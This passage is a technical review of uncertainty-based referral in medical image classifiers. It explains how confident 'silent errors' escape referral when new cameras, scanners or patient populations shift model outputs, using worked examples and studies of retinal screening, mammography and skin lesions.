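# Confident errors that uncertainty-based referral misses when data come from new devices or populations

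## How uncertainty-based referral works and what counts as a silent error

In uncertainty-based referral, an automatic classifier gives each prediction a confidence score, which ranks cases from most to least trustworthy. Predictions with high scores stand, and cases with low scores go to a human expert or to a stronger, more resource-intensive system. Chow described classifiers that may abstain in 1957, and researchers now study the idea under several names, including selective classification and failure detection. Much of the work concerns medical images, in the hope that software will handle the easy cases and leave clinicians more time for the hard ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) cites triage systems that already include such a step.

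Suppose an eye clinic screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The clinic buys a new camera and photographs a patient who has the disease. The classifier, which was trained on the old camera's images, grades the eye as healthy with 97% confidence. The clinic's specialist reviews only cases where the classifier's confidence is below 90%, so nobody checks this photograph before the patient goes home.

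The patient is hypothetical, but such confident errors do occur. In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) used retinal photographs from India to test a model trained to grade American ones. The model graded some healthy eyes as diseased, and it made a significant fraction of these false alarms with high confidence.

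### The referral rule and its four outcomes

The rule needs a classifier m, a confidence score g and a threshold τ. For an image x:

- if g(x) ≥ τ, accept the prediction m(x);
- otherwise, refer the case.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule to give four separate lines of research a common basis. Any function that gives each image a number can serve as g. The number need not be a probability or come from the classifier.

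A clinic can fix either the confidence threshold for referral or the share of cases it refers. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) uses a fixed share, referring the most uncertain images and assessing the model on the rest. The two methods give much the same results on familiar data but differ when the data change. If a new camera lowers every confidence score, a fixed threshold sends the specialist many more cases, while a fixed share keeps the workload steady but accepts cases at lower confidence than before.

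The referral threshold is also different from the decision threshold, which is the probability of disease above which the classifier labels an eye diseased. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, separates the two because lowering the decision threshold reduces missed disease by labeling more eyes diseased, correctly or not, while referral sends eyes with uncertain predictions to a person.

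Every case ends in one of four ways.

| | Accepted | Referred |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | Work saved | Needless referral |
| Prediction wrong | Silent error | Error caught |

A silent error is therefore a wrong prediction whose confidence score is high enough for the system to accept it. Two things have to go wrong together, as Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, stress: the classifier errs, and the confidence score gives no warning. (The "error caught" cell also assumes that the human reader gets the case right.)

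Papers classify and name these errors differently. Jaeger and colleagues count an accepted error as a false positive, because the system wrongly trusted it. Bungert and colleagues count it as a false negative, because the system failed to detect it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, use "silent" more loosely, for wrong outputs that look no less confident than correct ones. In the stricter sense, whether an error is silent depends on the referral threshold. At τ = 0.98, the retinal image would have gone to the specialist, but so would every correct prediction that scored between 0.90 and 0.98. A high enough threshold would leave no silent errors, but only by referring nearly every case.

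### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest score is available from almost any neural network. The last layer produces one raw number, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum over all classes. **Softmax confidence** is the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, it depends only on the gap between the logits, and a gap of about 3.5 is enough for 97%. The calculation does not measure whether the image resembles the training images.

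**Monte Carlo dropout** runs the same image through one network many times. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any few of them. Normally all units are back on after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep switching random units off at test time. Each pass then uses a slightly different network and gives slightly different probabilities. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is a sign of uncertainty. Jaeger and colleagues use 50 passes per image. Bernhardt and colleagues switch off each unit with 10% probability.

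A **deep ensemble** consists of several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) uses five networks that start from different random weights and are trained on all the training images in different random orders. Their predicted probabilities are then averaged with equal weight. The paper reports that giving each network its own random resample of the data, an older way to make ensemble members differ, made the results worse. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. The networks still have much in common, so whether they disagree when they are wrong has to be tested.

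Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles each produce a set of predictions, which must then be reduced to a single confidence score. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) organize their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, around this distinction between producing predictions and scoring them. One possible score is the top probability of the averaged prediction, which is softmax confidence applied to the average. Another is the entropy of that average. A third measures only how much the individual predictions disagree. Two papers that both report on "ensembles" may therefore have tested quite different scores.

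### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes, it peaks at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when the probability is split evenly. The nat is the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. For a single network and two classes, entropy and softmax confidence rank cases identically, so choosing between them does not affect referral.

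With several models the entropy of the averaged prediction splits in two. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give an early statement of the split for Bayesian networks, which keep a whole distribution over their weights. For M models with predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄ it reads:

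H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual models, stands for aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the label itself that more data of the same kind would not remove. The remainder, the mutual information, stands for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of how inputs relate to labels. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the mutual information as the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if one knew the model's true parameters. In practice, it measures how much the models disagree.

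Here are three sets of five models, all looking at the diseased eye from the new camera.

| Probability of "healthy" from each model | Average | Total entropy | Average model entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.594 | 0.675 | 0.135 | 0.541 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 0.673 | 0.019 |

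In the first row, all five models are wrong in the same way. The mutual information is exactly zero and the total entropy is only about 0.13 nats, so neither score would trigger a referral. The formula classifies this small uncertainty as aleatoric, although the patient's diagnosis isn't random. Because the calculation doesn't use the true label, every number in the row would be the same if the eye were healthy and all five models were right.

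In the second row, each ensemble member is as confident as before, but the members split three to two. The mutual information is about 0.54 nats and the total entropy is close to its maximum. Both scores are high enough to trigger referral to the specialist, which is how ensembles are meant to work when their members disagree.

The third row shows a weakness of mutual information. The models split three to two again, but each has low confidence, and the mutual information drops to about 0.02. A system that referred cases by mutual information alone would treat this case as nearly as safe as the first, while one that used total entropy would refer it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether mutual information is an appropriate measure of epistemic uncertainty and whether the total should be split into a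 sum at all. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either part depending on the class of models and the features chosen. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" on a computed number therefore deserve some caution.

### Measuring how well referral works

Coverage is the share of cases the system keeps, and the referral rate is one minus coverage. The risk at a given coverage is the error rate among the cases kept. Suppose the retinal image ranks second in confidence among ten cases.

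| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage down to this case | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | wrong | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.94 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.71 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.64 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

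With the clinic's threshold of 0.90, the system accepts five cases, one of which is a silent error. It refers the other five, catching two errors and making three needless referrals. Referral cuts the error rate from 30% across all cases to 20% among accepted ones. Making the threshold stricter would raise this rate before lowering it. At 20% coverage, half of the accepted predictions are wrong.

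Plotting the last column against coverage gives the **risk-coverage curve**. The **risk-coverage area** is the average height of the curve, here 0.237. If the same three errors had been at the bottom of the list, the area would be 0.065, the lowest possible for three errors in ten. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area as the main measure because it reflects both how often the classifier errs and how well the score identifies the errors. They interpret it as the rate of silent errors averaged over all thresholds.

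Values from different papers are not always comparable, because papers may calculate them differently from the same predictions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the range they span, which would give 0.246 for the list above.

Confident errors weigh heavily in the area. The error in second place contributes 0.193 of the 0.237 because it is among the accepted cases at nine of the ten steps, and at the first of these it is one of only two. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight excessive and propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, including referred ones, before averaging. On the same list, their measure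 is 0.13, of which the confident error contributes 0.09. A heavy penalty is defensible when silent errors are the main concern, but it means that one or two cases near the top of a list can decide a comparison between methods.

**Failure AUROC** depends only on how the scores rank the predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the score is uninformative and 1 means perfect separation. The list has seven correct predictions and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The correct prediction scores higher in 14 of them, so the failure AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. This differs from the ordinary AUROC of a diagnostic test, which measures how often diseased eyes score above healthy ones.

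Jaeger and colleagues warn that failure AUROC can be higher for a worse classifier. For example, if the model had also got the ninth case in the list wrong, it would make four errors instead of three, yet its failure AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 0.79 because the new error is easy to detect. The risk-coverage area would rise from 0.237 to 0.258, correctly indicating worse performance.

The area has the opposite problem. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its curve may be lower even when its score is no better at exposing errors. They therefore prefer failure AUROC. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, try to isolate the quality of the ranking by subtracting the best achievable area, which leaves 0.172 for the original list. Traub and colleagues object that this difference still depends on accuracy. No single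 measure is sufficient, and a claim that one method "detects failures better" means little without the classifiers' accuracy.

Some medical studies instead plot a performance measure, such as accuracy, against the referral rate. If the score works, performance should rise as the system refers more cases. The average height of this curve is the **referral-curve area**, and higher is better. Srivastava and colleagues abbreviate it as AURC, which others use for the risk-coverage area, where lower is better.

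### Why calibration is a different property

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size.

Referral by threshold requires wrong predictions to score lower than right ones, which is a separate property from calibration. Bernhardt and colleagues show the difference with a toy example. They simulate 10,000 cases, each with a probability of a correct prediction drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One model reports exactly that probability as its confidence. A second model makes the same predictions but reports 0.9 plus a tenth of the true probability, so its confidence always falls between 0.9 and 1. The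 calibration error is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but the failure AUROC is 0.82 for both because the order of the cases is the same. A clinic could use the overconfident model just as well if it set its threshold at a suitable value above 0.9.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for referral. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every case, it gives no reason to refer one case before another. Good calibration also does not rule out silent errors, because three in every hundred predictions made with a calibrated confidence of 97% are still wrong.

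Better calibration therefore does not necessarily improve referral. Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for poor calibration, divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. When Mardhani applied it to a retinal classifier, the calibration error fell from 0.035 to 0.019, but the model still missed the same 17 diseased eyes and raised the same 27 false alarms. Temperature scaling also cannot change how cases rank by confidence when there are two classes, though with more classes the ranking can shift somewhat because the top probability depends on every logit. Calibration does matter when a person acts on the number, such as a doctor who sees "97%" and takes it literally.

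### Kinds of shift

The error in the retinal case occurred after a change of camera. Researchers call any difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift, and they distinguish kinds of shift by what changes.

- **Covariate shift** means that the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. The photographs look different, but the same signs still mean disease.
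- **Acquisition shift** is a change in the inputs caused by a different device, protocol or site. The new camera is an example.
- **Population shift** means that the patients differ, for instance in age, ethnicity or other illnesses. It often changes how common the disease is as well.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label, so that the same image calls for a different answer. Mardhani grades retinopathy from 0 to 4 and counts grade 2 and above as needing a specialist. At a clinic that drew the line at grade 1, some of the model's correct answers would become errors without a single pixel changing.

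In practice, these shifts occur together. The American and Indian photographs in the study by Srivastava and colleagues differ in camera technology, image quality, demographics, accompanying illnesses and the frequency of each label. A classifier may still grade most images from a new camera correctly despite the shift. Jaeger and colleagues therefore insist on judging a confidence score by whether it identifies the classifier's mistakes rather than unfamiliar images.

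## How a new camera or clinic pushes wrong predictions far from the decision boundary

A new camera causes silent errors most directly by changing the classifier's output for a whole class of patients. Many of these patients' outputs then fall far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and the usual confidence scores rank these errors among the safest predictions.

### Entropy measures only the distance from the boundary

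With two classes, the network's output comes down to one number z, the logit for "diseased" minus the logit for "healthy". (From here on, "logit" means this difference.) The network predicts disease when z is above 0, and the entropy of its prediction is

H = ln(1 + e^(−|z|)) + |z| / (1 + e^|z|).

Entropy depends only on the absolute value of the logit z. It is 0.69 nats at the boundary, 0.37 at a logit of 2 or −2, and 0.13 at 3.5 or −3.5 (the misgraded eye at the hypothetical clinic has a logit of about −3.5). Referring every case above some entropy threshold therefore means referring every case with a logit between −L and L, for some L.

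Uncertainty-based referral works if most errors fall near the decision boundary. On familiar data they usually do, because training penalizes confident mistakes far more than uncertain ones. Mistakes on images from a camera that was absent from training were never penalized in this way.

Suppose healthy eyes at the training site have normally distributed logits with mean −3 and standard deviation 2. At a new site, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 1, so the classifier calls most healthy eyes diseased. The table shows results for 1,000 healthy eyes at the new site and compares specificity (the share of healthy eyes that the classifier calls healthy) among accepted cases at both sites.

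| Logits referred | New site: accepted, right | New site: accepted, wrong | Specificity, new site | Specificity, training site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 309 | 691 | 31% | 93% |
| −1 to 1 | 159 | 500 | 24% | 97% |
| −2 to 2 | 67 | 309 | 18% | 99% |
| −3 to 3 | 23 | 159 | 13% | 99.7% |

Referral with the middle band reduces the number of silent errors at the new site from 691 to 309. It catches 55% of the errors but needlessly refers 78% of the correct predictions, so the accepted predictions are wrong more often than the site's predictions overall.

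Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They define a prediction's margin as its confidence if it is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Their result applies when the margins in a group of cases have a symmetric distribution whose tail meets a regularity condition, as the normal distribution does. A stricter confidence threshold then raises accuracy on the group's unreferred cases if the classifier was right more than half the time before referral, and lowers it if the classifier was right less than half the time.

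Real logit distributions are often lopsided, so referral can make the remaining predictions less accurate even when most predictions are right. Suppose that 80% of the healthy eyes at a site have logits around −2 and the other 20% around 4, both with standard deviation 1. Specificity is 78% without referral. Among the eyes that are not referred, it drops to 67% if the clinic refers eyes with logits between −2 and 2, and to 43% if it refers those between −3 and 3.

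An average over all patients can hide worse performance on the new camera. Suppose 900 of 1,000 healthy eyes are photographed with the old camera and 100 with the new one. Referring scores between −2 and 2 raises overall specificity from 87% to 95% but lowers specificity on the new camera from 31% to 18%. About 85% of the silent errors then come from the new camera, which photographed only a tenth of the eyes. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of faces, where referral improved average accuracy but reduced it for the group with the lowest accuracy.

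### Why a change of device moves the output

A device can shift the logit without altering any sign of disease. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with simulated cases that each have two features. The first feature has a mean of 0 in class A and 5 in class B, and the second has a mean of 0 at the training site and 5 at the new one. Each feature has a variance of 1, and their correlation within each class is 0.4.

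Feature 2 carries no information about the class by itself, but the best linear classifier for the training site still uses it. The two features share some random variation, so subtracting part of feature 2 removes noise from feature 1. With these numbers, the best logit for class B is roughly 6.0 × (feature 1) − 2.4 × (feature 2) − 14.9. At the new site feature 2 is higher by 5, and its negative weight lowers every logit by about 12. This moves class A cases further onto the correct side of the boundary. For class B, the mean logit falls from 14.9 to 3.0 and the error rate rises from 0.3% to 29%. About three in five of those errors have logits below −2.

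Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a network to find cancers in mammograms and set its decision threshold on images from Hologic scanners in the UK. On images from IMS Giotto scanners in Hungary, the network still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as before, but the whole distribution of scores had shifted. Calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.29, and Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.30 at the original threshold. The researchers then remapped the new scores to match the old distribution while preserving their order, and the index rose to 0.65. Because the order was unchanged, the loss came from where the scores lay relative to the threshold. On Siemens and GE scanners, the balance between sensitivity and specificity also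 changed, but the index was about the same before and after remapping, so a new device does not always reduce performance this much.

Those scanners also served different patients, so to isolate the effect of image processing, Roschewitz and colleagues sharpened images from the original scanners, as a manufacturer's software update might. This alone caused a sudden, substantial change in the balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

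Commercial products have the same weakness. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program. It scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. Cancers that radiologists had found at screening had a median score of 75 on Siemens devices, 74 on GE and 28 on Philips. With a common threshold of 23, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers on Philips devices, 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. With a separate threshold for Philips, it still missed 8. According to an executive of the software's manufacturer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. Blum and colleagues suspect that this explains the gap, but they also mention image processing and positioning. The number of cancers is small.

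This displacement may show up only in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography system, covers a retrospective test on 115,973 mammograms and a trial deployment at 12 sites. The deployment revealed a distribution shift that required recalibrating the threshold.

These mammography studies show that a device can shift scores and, in the Swiss case, that it can push many cancers toward the healthy end of the scale. None of them tested referral by confidence. Evidence on how such shifts affect referral comes mainly from retinal screening.

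### From American to Indian retinal photographs

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* first reported the failure, and Srivastava and colleagues later traced its cause. Both studies trained networks to detect retinopathy of grade 2 or above on 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, an American collection, and tested them on 2,929 photographs from APTOS, an Indian one.

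A clinic that checked only performance without referral would have seen no problem with the move to India. The benchmark's plain network had a diagnostic AUROC (not failure AUROC) of 0.92 on the Indian photographs, against 0.87 on the American ones. Almost every method in the benchmark exceeded the British health service's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the Indian data, while only the variants with dropout did so on the American data.

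The trouble appeared when the benchmark referred the most uncertain cases and calculated AUROC on the rest.

| Method and test data | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, American | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Plain network, Indian | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, Indian | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Deep ensemble of three, Indian | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
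| Mean-field variational inference, Indian | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

An AUROC of 0.55 is close to guessing. The exception in the last row is a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a spread for each weight. It was stable, but it had one of the lower starting values on the Indian data and the worst results among the methods in this table on the American data.

Srivastava and colleagues reported the same pattern with a milder drop, first in a workshop paper, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*, and then in the fuller study. Their plain network's AUROC fell from 0.94 without referral to 0.91 at 50% referral and 0.82 at 70%. Its architecture and data match the benchmark's, so the gap between its 0.82 and the benchmark's 0.55 suggests that the size of the drop depends heavily on details of training. On American photographs, AUROC rose as more cases were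 referred, as it should.

Accuracy on the Indian photographs changed much less than AUROC. Averaged over referral rates, it was 0.90, slightly above the 0.86 without referral. Accuracy can stay high while AUROC falls. Suppose that, of 100 accepted eyes, 80 are diseased and 20 are healthy, and the classifier grades all the diseased eyes correctly but calls 10 of the healthy ones diseased. Accuracy is 90%, but half of the healthy eyes are false alarms. If each false alarm scores higher than half of the diseased eyes, AUROC is only 0.75. A referral curve based on accuracy alone can therefore hide a failure that mainly affects one class.

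Srivastava and colleagues plotted the logits for each class and found that healthy Indian eyes had a long tail on the "diseased" side of the decision boundary. The classifier was more confident about some of these false alarms than about any of its correct "healthy" grades. Raising the referral rate removed correctly graded healthy eyes from the accepted set but left the false alarms in the tail. Missed disease, by contrast, mostly had high entropy, so referral caught much of it.

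Two possible remedies, Monte Carlo dropout and REMEDIS, did not prevent the failure, either separately or combined. With dropout, AUROC was 0.96 without referral, but it fell steeply once the referral rate passed 10% and averaged 0.86 over all rates. REMEDIS is a framework designed to make medical classifiers more robust to new sites through self-supervised pretraining. The network first trained on unlabeled photographs from both countries, learning to produce similar internal representations for altered copies of the same photograph. It then learned to grade from the American labels. Its AUROC was 0.95 without referral and averaged 0.82 over all referral rates, which was lower than the plain network's average.

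The pretraining had an unwelcome side effect. Two summary dimensions of the network's internal representation were enough to tell American from Indian photographs with 63% accuracy before this step and 74% after it. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to group photographs by contrast and resolution, which differ between the collections but have little to do with disease. The network therefore held usable information about where a photograph came from, while entropy, calculated from the final output alone, ignored it. (Their own repairs, which did restore rising curves, use unlabeled Indian photographs in another way or set separate referral cutoffs for "healthy" and "diseased" predictions.)

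The problem also occurs outside retinal imaging. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested referral on tissue images from clinics and scanners absent from training. When referral used the epistemic uncertainty from CreDE, an existing ensemble method, accuracy on the remaining cases fell as the system rejected more. The paper's proposed method did better. Because CreDE's uncertainty score measures disagreement among ensemble members, logits shifted far from the decision boundary may explain only part of the failure.

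### A retinal foundation model on a second dataset

A July 2026 study by Mardhani shows how far internal and external results can diverge. In the study, RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal images, stays fixed and turns each photograph into 1,024 numbers. Only a small final classifier, or head, learns from labeled data. One of the heads uses SNGP, a design meant to make predictions less certain as inputs move away from the training data.

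Mardhani trained this head on 2,930 APTOS photographs and evaluated it on 366 others from the same collection. It missed 3 of the 154 diseased eyes. Referring the 73 photographs with the highest entropy, about 20%, removed all three misses from the accepted cases and left a specificity of 91%. The result is encouraging, but it is based on only three missed cases, and Mardhani had chosen this version of the head for its sensitivity.

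The same head, without retraining, then graded 1,878 photographs from DDR, another public collection. It missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes. Referring the 20% of photographs with the highest entropy left 519 misses among the accepted cases, compared with about 493 if the same number had been referred at random. Referral by entropy removed 37% of the correctly detected diseased eyes but only 16% of the missed ones, so sensitivity fell from 27% overall to 22% among accepted cases. Using a variance score from the same head instead left 478 misses, slightly fewer than random referral would.

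As in the invented example, referral removed correct predictions faster than wrong ones. Unlike with the Hungarian mammograms, the classifier could also no longer rank patients reliably. Its AUROC on DDR was 0.58, and the best alternative decision threshold still left 585 misses, so shifting the scores back could not have fixed it.

Referral on DDR caught 44% of the misses made by a Bayesian head trained on DDR's own training photographs. That head missed 129 diseased eyes without referral and 72 with about 20% referred. Mardhani did not transfer this head or the plain softmax head from APTOS to DDR, so the study cannot separate the effect of the SNGP-style design from the effect of the move between collections. It does show that a design meant to detect unfamiliar inputs gave little protection in this case.

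### Malignant lesions that look benign

In the cases above, the new site changed the images in ways that may not matter to a human reader. A classifier can also be confidently wrong because the disease itself looks different. Bungert and colleagues found examples by inspecting individual images of skin lesions. They held out all images from one hospital, the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and trained on the rest.

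To find the errors, researchers compressed the classifier's internal representation of each image to three dimensions and plotted it as a point that they could select to view the image. Images that the classifier represents similarly appear close together. Some malignant lesions from the held-out hospital lay deep inside the cluster of benign ones. They were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, where benign lesions tended to have those features. Some of them caused silent errors.

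Here the classifier correctly applied what it had learned. If small, bright, round lesions were almost always benign at the training hospitals, high confidence was justified there. More training or better calibration on the same data would strengthen the mistake.

It is unclear how common such look-alikes are, because Bungert and colleagues identified them by inspection without giving a count, and a three-dimensional plot distorts some distances. Most of the silent errors in their plot lay near the border between the clusters, not deep inside the wrong one. The confidence score in that example came from ConfidNet, an extension of the classifier that learns to estimate confidence, and it can be high at the border, where softmax confidence should be low. The overall harm was also modest. With softmax confidence, the area under the risk-coverage curve for skin lesions rose only from 0.54% to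 0.80%, averaged over two held-out hospitals.

Look-alikes also occur without any change of site. Among lung nodules from the same source as the training data, the most confident errors included malignant nodules with typically benign features. In one very confident error on a skin lesion, the lesion may have been mislabeled. Image quality can also create a look-alike. When the researchers artificially brightened a photograph of a malignant lesion, the skin looked smoother and the lesion more benign, and the classifier made a silent error.

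### Which of these cases are covariate shift

Under pure covariate shift, the correct answer for a given image stays the same, so every confident error comes from the classifier. If labeling or prevalence also changes, some apparent errors may have another source. The comparisons above differ considerably in how much labeling and prevalence change.

| Comparison | What changed | How common the disease was |
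|---|---|---|
| Original to sharpened mammograms | Image processing only | Unchanged |
| British to Hungarian mammograms | Device, country | 2.5% and 1.8% of images |
| Siemens to Philips mammograms, Switzerland | Mainly the device | 5.3 and 5.7 detected cancers per 1,000 |
| American to Indian retinas | Device, image quality, population, perhaps grading | 20% and 41% |
| APTOS to DDR retinas | Collection, perhaps grading | 41% and 45% |

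The sharpened mammograms give the clearest evidence, because the patients and their diagnoses were the same. The Swiss comparison is nearly as clear, because the women attended the same program and the link between device and score remained after adjustment for age, breast density and medical history.

The retinal shift from the United States to India is harder to classify because disease was twice as common in the Indian collection. If diseased and healthy eyes each look the same at two sites, a change in prevalence moves every ideal logit by a constant, the change in the log odds of disease. The benchmark weighted its training so that both classes counted equally, as if half of the eyes were diseased. Correcting for a prevalence of 41% lowers each logit by about 0.4. That would reverse a few borderline predictions, but it cannot explain false alarms with logits of 3 or more.

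Grading may explain more of the confident errors. Both collections use the same scale, but different people applied it, and *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* notes that some labels are wrong. A few confident "false alarms" might be diseased eyes that a grader marked as healthy. Srivastava and colleagues report no second grading that would settle this. But graders should disagree mostly about eyes near the line between grades 1 and 2, so their disagreements are unlikely to explain all of the confident errors.

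If a malignant skin lesion from the new hospital has a visible sign of cancer that the classifier overlooked, the shift is covariate, and a better classifier could have caught it. If the lesion is indistinguishable from the benign lesions in the training data, the same appearance now carries a different risk, which is concept shift. In that case, neither a classifier nor a specialist could detect the error from the image alone.

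In a second experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, on chest X-rays, labeling and prevalence clearly changed between training and testing. They trained on CheXpert and tested on ChestX-ray14, two large public collections, for five conditions. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, with a different method for each collection. Between 46% and 59% of the training images were positive for a given condition, compared with 2% to 12% of the test images. Performance fell at higher referral rates for three of the five conditions, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Some of those confident errors may come from the new images, and others from differences in what the two sets of labels mean.

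## What posterior variance measures and which shifts leave it unchanged

Bayesian methods supplement entropy with posterior variance, which measures how much the output differs among the models that remain plausible after training. A high variance means that the training data did little to constrain the prediction. For linear regression, the variance has an exact formula that shows which changes at a new site can raise it.

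### The formula contains no labels

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a severity score, as a weighted sum of input features. For a case with features x and weights w, the model assumes that

y = xᵀw + noise,

where the noise has variance σ². Before training, the weights have a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix S, called the prior. The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) derives the distribution after training, called the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the training labels. Both are exponentials of quadratic functions of w, so their product is again a normal distribution. Its covariance matrix is

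Σ = (XXᵀ/σ² + S⁻¹)⁻¹,

where each column of X is one training input. The prediction for a new case is a weighted sum of these uncertain weights, so its epistemic variance is

xᵀΣx.

The training labels affect the average weights but not Σ, at least if the noise level is fixed in advance. Labels at a new site affect neither, because they were not used in training.

If a model has a single weight, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the squares of its training inputs add up to 99, the posterior variance of the weight is 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01. At x = 2 the variance of the prediction is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.2.

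Suppose the true slope is 1 at the old site and −1 at the new one. Training gives an average slope of about 0.99, so the model predicts 1.98 at x = 2. The correct value at the new site is −2, so the error is about 4. The standard deviation is still 0.2, which makes the error about 20 standard deviations. Including the label noise does not help, because the total variance is 1.04 at both sites. Ten times as much data from the old site would leave the error at about 4 and shrink the standard deviation to 0.06.

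| Input x | True slope at new site | Prediction | Correct value | Error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.98 | −2 | 3.98 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | −1 | 9.9 | −10 | 19.9 | 1.0 |

The standard deviation depends on the input but not on the slope. A system that referred cases with a standard deviation above 0.5 would accept the wrong prediction in the second row and refer the nearly perfect one in the third.

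Neural network classifiers have no such exact formula, but the conclusion about labels also holds for them. Any uncertainty score that depends only on the trained model and the image will be the same at two clinics, even if they label that image differently. For example, such scores stay the same if a clinic sets its threshold for retinopathy at grade 1 instead of grade 2.

### Moving the predictions without spreading them

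Variance also stays the same when the predictions of all the plausible models shift by the same amount. The 2025 paper *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* illustrates this with an artificial posterior whose predicted means are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Shifting them to between 1 and 3 changed none of the uncertainty measures the paper compared, but widening the range raised most of them.

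In classification, such a displacement can even reduce the measured disagreement. Suppose five models give a case logits of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviation of their probabilities is 0.165. If a new camera adds 4 to every logit, the logits stay equally far apart, but the standard deviation of the probabilities drops to 0.015 because the softmax function compresses differences near 0 and 1. The displaced outputs seen in retinal screening can therefore affect a Bayesian method or an ensemble just as they affect a single network.

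### Which shifts can raise the variance

The formula suggests the following division. The examples are illustrative.

| Shift | Example | Effect on posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Concept shift at familiar inputs | A clinic draws the line for disease at a lower grade | None |
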